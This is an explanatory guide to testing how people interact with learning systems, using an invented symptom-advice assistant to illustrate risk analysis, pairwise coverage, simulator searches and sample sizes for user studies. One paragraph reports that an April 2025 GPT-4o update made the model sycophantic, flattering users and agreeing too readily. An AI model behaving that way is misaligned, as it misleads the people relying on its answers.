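# Testing how people and learning systems interact, before and after release

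## What has to be tested when people use a learning system

A learning system is a product whose behaviour comes from an algorithm trained on data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, driverless cars and programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans are all learning systems. Some stay fixed after release, while others keep changing. Developers usually test them by running the algorithm on a large set of cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. These tests are easy enough to repeat every night, but they don't involve anyone using the product.

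Whether a learning system helps or harms someone depends on what people do before and after it produces its output. A patient may leave out a crucial symptom or ignore sound advice. An operator may notice an error too late. The test should therefore cover the *human-machine system*, which is the learning system together with the people whose actions affect its results.

People interact with a learning system in different roles. A *user* works with the system for their own purpose, like someone who types symptoms into a health chatbot. A *supervisor* has to catch the system's errors, like an operator who monitors a fleet of driverless cars. A *bystander* is affected without having chosen to be, like the driver of an ordinary car on the same road. One person can hold two roles at once. The driver of a partly automated car is a user, but also a supervisor who must take over when the automation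 reaches its limits. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) use driving to explain what different tests are for. They accept that a driverless car needs rigorous tests on its own, and add that these answer a different question from tests of the car among the people around it.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the report of a session at a summit in Seoul, that the word "system" should include the humans whose actions affect performance. They point out that many military products rely on a person to step in and fix the machine's errors, an assumption testers generally do not check. Testers also tend to forget that a person may overrule a machine that was right. IMDRF, the international forum of medical device regulators, likewise says in *Good machine learning practice for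 medical device development* (2025) that manufacturers should assess the human-AI team in its intended setting, including overreliance and foreseeable misuse, "rather than just the device in isolation".

Testing an algorithm alone can miss how its output changes people's decisions. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite each of 100 medical cases as a simulated conversation between doctor and patient, and then to summarize that conversation. They asked four language models and 36 medical students whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The models' answers barely changed between the original cases and the two rewritten versions, but the students recommended more self-care and fewer resources when they read the conversations or summaries. Some of that shift may be a fair response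 to details that the rewriting lost or played down. Still, a developer who tested only the models would have concluded that the summaries were harmless, even though they changed the students' decisions.

### What is different about a learning system

With ordinary software, a programmer turns requirements into code, a tester checks the code against the requirements, and the team normally expects every test to pass before release. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain why this process doesn't work when a system learns its logic from data. Nobody has written down the right output for every possible input, so testers have no complete specification to test against. For many inputs, they also lack an *oracle*, a reliable source of the right answer. Teams therefore accept a system if its overall score on the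 test set meets a threshold, even though it fails some cases.

Medical advice is difficult to test without an oracle, a reliable way to tell which answers are right. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each with a reference answer for how urgently the patient needed care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases on other models and noted that 24 of the reference answers covered two levels of urgency. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers for that study chose a level within the accepted range in only 6. Because these 15 were selected for being disputed, the result does not measure how often doctors reject the reference answers in general. It does mean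 that some of what such a test counts as machine error is disagreement among doctors about the right advice. Agreement among the students in the MedPerturb experiment was also low, between about 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

Learning systems can also react strongly to changes that should not matter. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages by adding typos or extra spaces, making the tone more hesitant or more colourful, or changing markers of gender, while keeping the clinical facts. They then asked four language models what the patient should do. All nine kinds of change raised the share of responses that advised managing at home, by 7 to 9 percent according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and the size of the effect may differ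 in current ones.

This sensitivity persists in newer models, but it varies more across models and cases than a single percentage suggests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five newer models on one asthma emergency, keeping the medical content identical and changing only the form of the reply. When the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both forms. Across the full 60 cases, the difference was small and in the other direction, with six models averaging 81.8% on the original exam-style prompt and 78.7% when they answered patient-style rewrites in free text. An average can therefore stay nearly the same while the results on a single case change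 completely. A pass on one case is weak evidence about a nearly identical one, and even the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

The last peculiarity is that retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas correcting one rule in ordinary software usually leaves the rest of the code as it was. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a new version with a higher overall score may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly.

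OpenAI ran into a form of this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its tests before release had generally looked good, and that the few users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. The company suspected that training on users' ratings had contributed, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Users were influencing the system while it influenced what they read, and a test set with fixed questions doesn't capture either effect.

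Older testing methods are still relevant. Helmer and colleagues say that the goals of testing have not fundamentally changed, and that operators were surprising designers long before equipment contained any AI.

### An invented example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a company plans to release a symptom-advice assistant. An adult describes symptoms and answers some questions, and the assistant advises staying at home, seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. In this invented example, one consultation in 100 is an emergency. A *missed emergency* is one in which the person decides to stay at home after using the assistant. The company's target is fewer than 1 missed emergency per 1,000 emergencies, or fewer than 1 per 100,000 consultations.

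Whether an emergency counts as missed depends on what the person decides, whatever the assistant advised. If the assistant advises an ambulance and the user stays in bed, the emergency is missed, even though a test of the algorithm alone would score the advice as correct. It is not missed if the assistant wrongly advises rest but the user's sister drives them to hospital anyway. The target covers only missed emergencies, so an assistant that sent everyone to hospital by ambulance would meet it if users obeyed, but would tie up ambulances that other people need. A real programme would also limit needless calls.

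This target measures something different from the best-known real-world figure, the 52% of emergencies for which Ramaswamy and colleagues found ChatGPT Health's advice not urgent enough. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the 52% comes from four written cases in 16 variants each, with 33 failures in 64 answers, and advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours counted as a failure. No patients made decisions in that test. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had the six models in their own study answer such emergencies in free text, 60% of the answers made going to emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Whether such an answer leads to a missed emergency depends on whether the patient does the check, and scoring the text alone cannot show that.

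A missed emergency is the assistant's main *critical failure*, an outcome of the human-machine system that causes serious harm or could directly cause it. The company can look for such failures in two kinds of test. In a *controlled test*, the tester sets the task and the conditions, using a laboratory, simulator, test track or written scenario. For example, a volunteer might read a description of crushing chest pain, consult the assistant and say what they would do next. A *field test* takes place where people will use the system, with real tasks and consequences. For example, someone having chest pain at home might consult the assistant.

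Other writers distinguish field tests from controlled tests differently. The US standards institute NIST described field testing in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) as a study of how people engage with AI in regular use. But NIST (2025) reports that the "field testers" in the pilot that followed received set tasks inside a test environment, such as planning a meal around a dietary restriction. By the definitions above, those were controlled tests with human participants. Readers may therefore want to check what participants did before giving a "field test" extra weight.

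The *operating conditions* are the places, users, tasks and circumstances for which the company releases the assistant, here adults asking about their own symptoms. The *interaction space* is every combination of people, tasks, conditions and system behaviours that can occur in use. It is far too large to test in full, so testers work from a stated list of interactions, or of combinations of their features. *Coverage* is the share of that list that the tests have exercised. It does not account for anything missing from the list, so a company could reach 100% and still know nothing about users who write in their second language.

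An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, fixed before testing, that the results must meet for release. The company's target describes the true rate of missed emergencies, which nobody can observe directly. To turn it into an acceptance criterion, the company still has to decide how many emergencies to test and how many misses to allow. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after testing and all safeguards. An assistant that only just met the target would still miss about 10 emergencies in a million consultations, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

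### Many cases for the algorithm, few people

Testers usually deal with the huge variety of inputs by running the algorithm on enormous numbers of cases. Helmer and colleagues regard this as "fundamentally incompatible" with human participants. They write that, for most systems, a study might at best get tens of people, each of whom can work through only a small number of cases. Such studies also tend to come late in development, when changes are hard to make. In 2024 they knew of no demonstrated way around the shortage of data from people, and they did not think anyone could yet simulate the human side in a validated way.

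Their figure comes from military work, where the participants are trained operators. A company with a consumer product can recruit more widely, but the imbalance remains. The MedPerturb experiment collected 28,800 answers from models and 7,200 from its 36 students. At about five minutes per case and $60 an hour, the students' work would take about 200 hours and cost $12,000, and it produced only yes-or-no answers to written cases. Each student gave about 200 answers, so if the group lacked a certain kind of reader, more answers from the same students would not have revealed it.

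The symptom assistant needs a larger study because the failure that matters is rare. If about 1% of consultations involve an emergency and 50 people each consult the assistant once about their own symptoms, there is a 60% chance that the study contains no emergencies. To see 1,000 emergencies, the company would need about 100,000 consultations. It could instead give every volunteer a card describing an emergency, which would provide enough cases, but a healthy person reading about chest pain may not behave like a frightened person who has it.

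Anyone planning tests for such a product therefore has to decide when testing is enough. More testing is not always practical. In driving, for example, showing safety through test mileage alone would take an impossible number of miles. The planner also has to know whether controlled tests resemble real use, since chatbots that did well on benchmarks have done much worse when real people asked the questions. Where controlled tests do not resemble use closely enough, only field tests can supply the missing evidence. The planner then has to keep the field tests safe, because an emergency missed by the symptom assistant could leave someone at home who needs an ambulance.

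## Listing the interactions and choosing which to test

A company that can test with only a few people has to give them the situations that matter most. To find those situations before recruiting volunteers, the company lists the people involved, breaks what they do into steps and asks what could go wrong at each step. It then adds misuse and bystanders, states the operating conditions, and ranks the possible mistakes by the harm they could cause. The list is usually still far too long to test in full, so the company also needs a way to choose among combinations.

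### People, steps and mistakes

The user of the symptom-advice assistant is an adult with symptoms, who is also the only supervisor because no nurse watches the conversation. Bystanders include people who wait longer for an ambulance because someone with heartburn followed the assistant's advice to call one.

Users also differ in ways that affect the result. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a guide from the US medical device regulator, mentions eyesight, memory, literacy, emotional state and the medical condition the device is for. Someone having a stroke may be unable to type. FDA revised the guide in August 2026, but the process it describes is largely the same, according to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy.

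The next job is to break the task into steps. FDA uses a blood glucose meter as its example, with seven steps that run from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. Interpreting the number and choosing an action are steps in their own right, although the user presses no buttons during either. At each step, analysts ask what the person might fail to notice, misunderstand or do wrongly, and what harm could follow. This is a *use-related risk analysis*. A short one for the symptom assistant might look like this:

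| Step | What could go wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the assistant | Starts typing when they should already be calling an ambulance | Treatment starts late |
| Describes the symptoms | Hasn't noticed a drooping face, or takes chest pain for indigestion | The assistant lacks the decisive symptom |
| Answers questions | Misunderstands a medical word or taps the wrong answer | The advice fits a different illness |
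| Reads the advice | Stops before the line about the ambulance | Stays at home in an emergency |
| Interprets the advice | Reads "if the pain is severe" and decides that theirs isn't | Stays at home in an emergency |
| Acts on it | Feels embarrassed to call, or waits for a partner to come home | Stays at home in an emergency |
| Saves a summary for the doctor | Forgets to save it | The doctor has to ask again |

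The FDA calls a step a *critical task* if doing it incorrectly, or not doing it at all, could cause serious harm. Every row here except the last describes a critical task.

Teams commonly fill in such a table in one of two ways. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start with each action and work forward to what might fail. In a fault tree analysis, they start with the harm and work back to its causes. FDA suggests that the team include someone who uses the device as well as engineers. With either method, the team can list only what it thinks of, and FDA warns that use errors often surprise the analysts, so it also recommends reading complaints about similar products and watching people use prototypes. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) describes the analysis as a document that manufacturers keep updating as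 they discover new risks.

The method has a gap when the product is a learning system. FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, and it excludes cases where the device alone was at fault. Someone who follows the assistant's wrong advice to stay in bed has done what the manufacturer expected, so an analyst who looked only for use errors would miss this case, though it is among the most dangerous.

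*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) covers such cases better. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for accidents that can happen without any part breaking. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, showing the instructions sent and the information returned. For each instruction, they work out when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for ways each of these could happen.

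For example, the assistant could fail to advise calling an ambulance during a heart attack, or advise it for someone with heartburn. It could also give the advice only after 15 questions, or withdraw it when the user says they feel fine. The last two errors are easy to miss in the table above because each row covers a single action by the user. STPA also identifies failures in which everyone behaves reasonably. For instance, a user mentions only a sore arm because nobody asked about breathing, and the assistant doesn't ask about breathing because the user mentioned only a sore arm.

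STPA doesn't give probabilities, and its results omit anyone left out of the diagram. The two methods work well together, since the company could use the task table to decide what volunteers should do in a test and STPA to decide which of the assistant's replies they should see.

### Misuse, bystanders and operating conditions

The company releases the assistant for adults asking about their own symptoms, but parents will also ask about a feverish baby. FDA treats use by people outside the intended group as foreseeable misuse if the manufacturer could have predicted it, and recommends evaluating it as far as possible. FDA distinguishes this from *abnormal use*, meaning sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable design could prevent. Exaggerating symptoms to get an earlier appointment is deliberate, but it is so predictable that the company should probably include it on the list.

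Bystanders need their own entries in the list because they may be untrained and unaware of the system. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger describe how a small company tested a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The light can harm people, so the robot has to detect anyone nearby and switch the lamps off. The engineers listed the person's distance, angle and posture, whatever might block the view, and how the robot was moving. Because distance can take any value, they divided it into ranges within which they expected the sensors to behave alike, a technique called *equivalence partitioning*. They then concentrated on the distances at which they were unsure whether the robot would detect someone.

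The same technique helps with the operating conditions, which the company has to state precisely enough to test. "Adults in Britain" would leave open whether the assistant supports people who write in Polish, use a screen reader or have no phone signal. For each of these cases, the company either promises that the assistant will work and tests whether it does, or excludes the case and tests what happens when someone tries to use the assistant anyway.

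The next step is to rank the interactions by risk, which normally combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. FDA advises giving severity more weight for use errors, because their probability is very hard to determine and analysts cannot foresee many of them until they watch people use the device. For the assistant, staying at home with a heart attack therefore ranks far above forgetting to save a summary.

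Most rows of the table can end in a death, so severity alone can't decide which to test first. The makers of the disinfection robot also estimated how likely someone was to detect each defect, which is a useful tie-breaker. A user who taps the wrong answer may notice when the next question makes no sense, but one who wrongly decides that their pain isn't severe gets no such hint, so that row should get more volunteers.

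### Too many combinations

A ranked list of single mistakes says little about circumstances that are dangerous only together. Suppose the company decides that six factors matter in an emergency:

- The emergency is a heart attack, stroke, asthma attack or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
- The user gives a full account, omits the key symptom or plays the symptoms down.
- English is the user's first language, a fluent second language or a language they speak only a little.
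- The assistant advises an ambulance, makes its advice depend on a check by the user, or wrongly advises staying at home.
- The user is alone or has company.
- It is day or night.

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations. With ten volunteers for each, the company would need 4,320 sessions, and adding a factor with three values would triple that.

Software testers reduce such numbers by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the example of a program that must run on Windows or Linux, on Intel or AMD processors, and with either of two internet protocols. There are eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests cover every pair. The reduction grows quickly with size. Twenty factors with ten values each have 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, but fewer than 200 tests can cover all the pairs.

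For the symptom assistant, 12 tests are enough:

| Test | Emergency | Account | English | Advice | Company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart attack | Full | First language | Ambulance | Yes | Day |
| 2 | Heart attack | Omits key symptom | Fluent | Depends on check | Yes | Night |
| 3 | Heart attack | Plays down | Limited | Stay at home | No | Day |
| 4 | Stroke | Full | Fluent | Stay at home | No | Night |
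| 5 | Stroke | Omits key symptom | Limited | Ambulance | No | Day |
| 6 | Stroke | Plays down | First language | Depends on check | Yes | Night |
| 7 | Asthma attack | Full | Limited | Depends on check | Yes | Day |
| 8 | Asthma attack | Omits key symptom | First language | Stay at home | Yes | Day |
| 9 | Asthma attack | Plays down | Fluent | Ambulance | No | Night |
| 10 | Sepsis | Full | First language | Depends on check | No | Night |
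| 11 | Sepsis | Omits key symptom | Fluent | Stay at home | No | Day |
| 12 | Sepsis | Plays down | Limited | Ambulance | Yes | Night |

For any two columns, every possible pair of values appears in at least one row. No smaller table could do this, because the four emergencies and three kinds of account form 12 pairs and each test can contain only one. To run these tests with volunteers, the company would have to script the assistant's replies, since it can't wait for the real assistant to make the mistake each test needs. It would also have to rearrange the table if some combination could not occur.

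Covering every triple takes at least 36 tests, because the factor with four values and any two factors with three values form 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 triples, and each test covers only one of them. The general measure is *t-way coverage*, the share of all possible combinations of values of any *t* factors that appear in at least one test. The 12 tests cover all 119 pairs, so their 2-way coverage is 100%. Each test contains 20 triples, so the 12 tests cover at most 240 of the 439 triples, for a 3-way coverage of at most 55%. Their 6-way coverage, the share of full combinations, is 12 out of 432, or less than 3%.

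One triple missing from the table is a heart attack in a user who plays down the pain and receives advice that depends on a check. The table includes each pair of these values, but never all three together. This combination could plausibly kill the user, because someone who plays down their pain may well do the same when the assistant asks them to judge how bad it is.

### Does the evidence for pairs apply to people?

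Testers accept gaps like this one because most software failures involve very few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* bases this *interaction rule* on thousands of failures. Most came from one factor or a pair, and progressively fewer from three or more. In NIST's example of a pair, a program fails only when the altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues examined, about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% from a pair. Three factors or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Kacker and Kuhn write in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six factors.

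These figures are a reason to test combinations of more than two factors. About 30% of the web server's failures occurred only when at least three factors combined, and tests that cover every pair would catch those only by chance.

The bigger difficulty is that the failures came from ordinary software, such as browsers, servers and databases. Programmers write conditions into such software, and each condition usually involves only a few variables, which may be why few factors are enough to trigger a failure. A language model has no comparable list of conditions. Its answer can depend on the whole wording of a message, including features that no tester would list as a factor. It can also depend on the form of the reply, as in the asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested.

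People also depart from the rule because they don't always respond the same way to the same conditions. A program with a fault triggered by two values will normally fail whenever those values occur, but a frightened person who speaks limited English may ignore the advice one day and follow it another. The combination of fear and limited English changes how likely a mistake is, which a single test can't measure. The NIST evidence therefore supports testing pairs, or preferably triples, to spread tests systematically across the listed factors. When a learning system and a person are involved, it doesn't show that few failures remain after those tests pass.

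### Searching with a simulator first

Testers can use a simulator to search for problems and then test those cases with people, rather than choosing all the cases in advance. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) did this with search-and-rescue drones. The name comes from *fuzz testing*, in which one program feeds another large numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks it. In *HIFuzz*, the inputs were things a pilot might do.

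A 2023 incident shows the kind of problem they were looking for. One of the team's drones crossed a geofence, the virtual boundary of its flying area, and climbed to 734 feet, far above the 400-foot legal limit. Several mistakes combined to send it that high, and none would have done so alone. The pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary. The throttle was also slightly too high, which made no difference until the drone left its automatic mode. The pilot then lost track of where the drone was heading and reacted late.

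The team read 272 reports of problems with their system and picked two incidents to explore, including this one. They listed the flight modes, stages of flight, throttle positions, winds, boundary settings and pilot actions involved, which gave about 160,524 configurations. A program standing in for the pilot flew 700 of them in a simulator. The team recorded the greatest height, flight length and how the drone landed, and marked flights with unusual results as abnormal.

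They then grouped similar flights into nine clusters. From each cluster that contained an abnormal flight, they took the one nearest the centre, and they added some odd cases from near the edges. The selection took about an hour and left 29 tests for people to fly in the simulator.

Two researchers on the team ran all 29 tests. One set up the tests while the other acted as pilot, using a real radio controller and following prompts on a phone. Four reviewers then judged the flights. They agreed immediately on 17, and after discussion they classed 19 of the 29 as problematic. The team had chosen the tests largely for their abnormal results, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often pilots get into trouble.

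It worked well as a search for faults. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that should cut the motors. One drone landed immediately, one flew back to its launch point, and one crashed after a conflict with its autopilot. The team had not known that the autopilot could ignore a human command. They also learned more about the throttle problem from earlier outdoor flights. Pilots nearly always remembered to adjust the throttle during take-off, but often set it slightly wrong because they were watching several drones at once. A reminder would not have helped, so the team redesigned the take-off to make the adjustment unnecessary. They confirmed this fix in the only field test they had run by the time they published.

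The pilot in these tests followed instructions from a phone about what to do and when. The designers therefore learned what the drone does after a given action, but little about how often pilots take that action unprompted or whether they could recover from the trouble it causes. The simulator also never reproduced a fault that, for months, affected about one in seven of the team's real take-offs, so more simulated flights would not have found it.

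The symptom company could copy the approach by running thousands of conversations with simulated patients. It could group the conversations by what the patient left out and what the assistant advised, then give a few from each group to volunteers. Simulated patients may not behave like real ones, but here they only have to help testers find cases worth trying with volunteers. Unlike the pilot in HIFuzz, the volunteers should decide for themselves what to do next.

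### How a coverage figure can mislead

Test coverage is measured against a list of factors that someone chose. Ortega and colleagues noticed that all the person-detection tests in the disinfection robot's procedures used natural light, the same room and a single person. The lighting, the room and the number of people were not among the listed factors, so full coverage would not have required testing under artificial light or with two people in the room.

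The table for the symptom assistant has similar gaps. It has no column for alcohol or for users who have already asked the assistant about the same chest pain five times and been told each time that it was nothing.

The robot's makers partly addressed this by supplementing the planned tests with sessions, two or three times a week, in which an engineer went out and tried to make the robot fail in new ways. Ortega and colleagues report that these sessions revealed corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed, and the engineers added the relevant ones to the planned tests. The symptom company could likewise let some volunteers use the assistant however they like. If several sessions in a row each reveal a factor nobody had listed, the list is still incomplete. Testers can also estimate how many problems they haven't yet found, though with wide uncertainty.

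Simon Burton, a vehicle safety engineer at Bosch, raises the same concern about driverless cars in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He asks how testers can argue that they have covered the operating conditions. He writes that simulation and component tests suit rare or dangerous situations that engineers already know about, but are less useful for arguing that a car will cope with unknown ones, so he thinks some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

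A coverage figure also doesn't show how many people tried each pair. Suppose one volunteer with limited English does test 7, carries out the check and decides to go to hospital. All 15 pairs in that row then count as covered. If one in five such people would have stayed at home, a test with a single volunteer would miss the problem four times out of five. Running a test once is often enough for software, but a pair tried by only one person is closer to untested than to tested, so the company should report the number of different participants for each pair.

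Finally, 2-way coverage gives every pair the same weight. Users with limited English appear in 4 of the 12 tests, whether they make up a third of real users or one in a hundred. So if volunteers stayed at home in 3 of the 12 tests, that would not mean the assistant misses a quarter of real emergencies.

### Choosing by severity or by frequency

To correct the equal weighting, testers can either assign more volunteers to cases where a mistake would do the most harm or choose cases in proportion to how often each occurs in use. These choices support different conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows.

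Suppose 5% of emergencies involve users with limited English, and 20% of these users would stay at home after using the assistant, compared with 1% of everyone else. The true overall rate of missed emergencies is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. That is far too high for release, and these users account for slightly more than half of the missed emergencies.

A company that tests 200 emergencies in proportion to use would include about 190 people from the large group and 10 from the small one. It would expect about four misses, which gives roughly the right overall rate. But only about two of those misses would come from the users with limited English, and there is an 11% chance that none would, so the company could easily fail to notice that language was the problem.

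If the company instead tests 100 people from each group, it should see about one miss in the large group and 20 in the small one. The difference would be obvious, and the company would know what to fix. But the combined result would be 21 misses in 200, or 10.5%, more than five times the true rate of 1.95%. To recover the true rate, the company has to weight each group's result by its share of real emergencies.

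That correction depends on accurate shares, which a company can rarely measure before release. It might use the shares from a telephone advice line, but people who phone a nurse may differ from people who type to a chatbot. Sampling in proportion to use has the same weakness, because it requires the same shares. Oversampling the dangerous cases at least gives a result for each group that stays valid even if the shares are wrong, provided the volunteers in each group resemble its real members.

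For a product whose worst failures are rare and deadly, it therefore makes sense to choose test cases by severity first, while the design can still change. The company looks for situations in which people stay at home when they shouldn't, fixes what it can and tests those situations again. Once it has a version it wants to release, it can estimate how many emergencies the assistant will miss only if it tests cases in proportion to use or applies defensible weights to the severity-based results.

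## How many people to test with

The number of volunteers a company needs depends on what it wants to learn. A handful of people per round is often enough to find problems it can fix. Showing that a serious mistake is rare may take anywhere from dozens to thousands of people, depending on how rare the mistake has to be. Showing that the assistant is better than what people use now requires a second group for comparison, usually with hundreds of people in each group.

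### The chance of seeing a problem at least once

Suppose a share *p* of users would run into a problem, such as misreading the words "if the pain is severe". A volunteer picked at random avoids it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* volunteers are picked independently, they all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so at least one runs into it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

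| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 5 people | Chance with 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 299 |

The last column gives the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is at most 0.05. A test with 15 people has only a slightly better than even chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in 20.

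The tester also has to notice the problem. A tester can easily count a volunteer who decides to stay at home, but may have to ask her afterwards to learn that she took "severe" to mean "unbearable". If testers recognize a problem in only half the sessions where it occurs, the effective *p* halves. Finding a problem that affects 5% of users then takes 119 people instead of 59.

### The dispute over five users

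The 31% in the table comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which analysed 11 studies of user interfaces. In five, people tried the interface, and in the other six, evaluators judged it against established principles. Nielsen and Landauer multiplied the formula above by the total number of problems and fitted the resulting curve to each study. The chance that one person would reveal the average problem ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31. At that mean, five people find about 85% of the problems, and "about five" became the standard answer to how many users a test needs.

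Nielsen and Landauer's results don't support five users as a general rule. The lowest average share of problems found by a single user, 0.12, came from a package of office programs, for which five users would have found only 47% of the problems. Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of each extra session against the value of finding more problems, and estimated that the best number of test users was 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. Nielsen later recommended three small studies of five people over a single study of 15.

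Jared Spool and Will Schroeder challenged the rule in 2001 with tests of shopping websites. Their firm, UIE, reports that the first five users revealed only 35% of the problems and that later users kept running into serious new ones. It estimated that one online music shop had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take about 90 tests. According to SIGCHI Bulletin (2001), 18 users found fewer than half of the problems the team predicted for a site. These percentages are uncertain because the totals are estimates, but they are far below 85%.

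UIE's explanation was that shopping sites can be more complex than the software in earlier studies. SIGCHI Bulletin pointed to the tasks, since traditional tests gave everyone the same well-defined ones, while shoppers looking for something they want may each take a different route through a site. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* defends the formula, but says that five users find 85% only of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only if the tasks and the kind of user stay the same. The symptom assistant is more like a shopping site, because volunteers describe their symptoms in their own words and each has a different conversation.

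Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, measured how much luck matters. Faulkner tested 60 people with the same software, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from the 60 at random and counted the problems each group had found. FDA's guide on human factors gives these results for 100 groups of each size:

| People in the group | Average share of known problems found | Share found by the worst group |
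|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

The average for groups of five matches the old rule almost exactly. But a company tests with only one such group, and it can't tell whether that group is typical or the worst one.

These results also show why using a single value of *p* overestimates how many problems testing will find. A value of 0.32 reproduces the average for five people, but it predicts that 15 people will find 99.7% of the problems. They found 97%, because the remaining problems were rarer than average. In a more extreme case, if half of all problems affect 61% of users and the other half affect 1%, the average is still 31%. Five people would then find nearly all of the common problems but only about one in 20 of the rare ones, or 52% overall.

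Five people are therefore a reasonable number for a round of repairs, if the company will test again. Common problems appear first, and fixing them makes the next round more informative. Nielsen and Landauer also cite some evidence from earlier user tests that severe problems are easier to find than minor ones. That is less reassuring for the symptom assistant, because a volunteer can misunderstand the advice and still finish the session satisfied and without visible trouble.

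### Why medical devices use 15

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for *human factors validation testing*, the final test of a medical device. It already recommended this number in 2009, according to Citeline's *Human Factors*. In its 2016 guide, FDA justifies the number with Faulkner's finding that 15 people revealed at least 90% of the problems. FDA calls 15 a practical minimum that some devices may need to exceed. It doesn't claim the number is statistically correct, and says the assumptions behind sample-size formulas don't hold in the real world.

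The August 2026 revision doesn't appear to have changed this. None of the changes Research Collective lists concerns the number of participants, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) says FDA still expects testing with representative users from each distinct group.

In the validation test, participants perform every critical task with the final design, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. Testers must not ask them to think aloud, because people don't do that at home. If real users will get no training, participants shouldn't get any either. Afterwards, testers interview them about errors, close calls and anything they found difficult.

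FDA gives an invented example of a test with an infusion pump. Three participants start to purge the line while it is still connected to the patient, and two others make no error but say that the same screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. The important result is why the errors happened, which the manufacturer learns from the interviews. FDA says the purpose is not to measure how often errors occur or to meet a numerical limit.

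A clean result from 15 people therefore can't show that errors are rare. The formula for finding problems gives the highest failure rate that the result allows. If the true rate is *p*, a test of *n* people has no failures with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, the 95% *upper bound* after a test without failures. For 15 people it is 18%. If 18% of users would wrongly stay at home, one in 20 tests with 15 people would still find nobody who did. One failure among the 15 would raise the bound to 28%.

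For more than about 30 people, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. Testing 59 people without a failure gives an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, and testing 300 gives 1%. To show that it meets its target of 1 missed emergency in 1,000, the symptom company would need to test about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

FDA's human-factors process also concentrates on the interface, which can be a weakness for learning systems. At a July 2026 town hall on what manufacturers should submit, FDA staff discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface alone, the human-factors part of its application needs only a conclusion and a short summary. The staff stressed that this rule covers the paperwork, not the testing. But a new algorithm can change what doctors see and how much they trust the software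 even if the interface stays the same, so the manufacturer may have good reason to test with people again.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Testers can use the problems they have seen to estimate how many new ones they will find in the next session. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does this using the number of problems seen exactly once.

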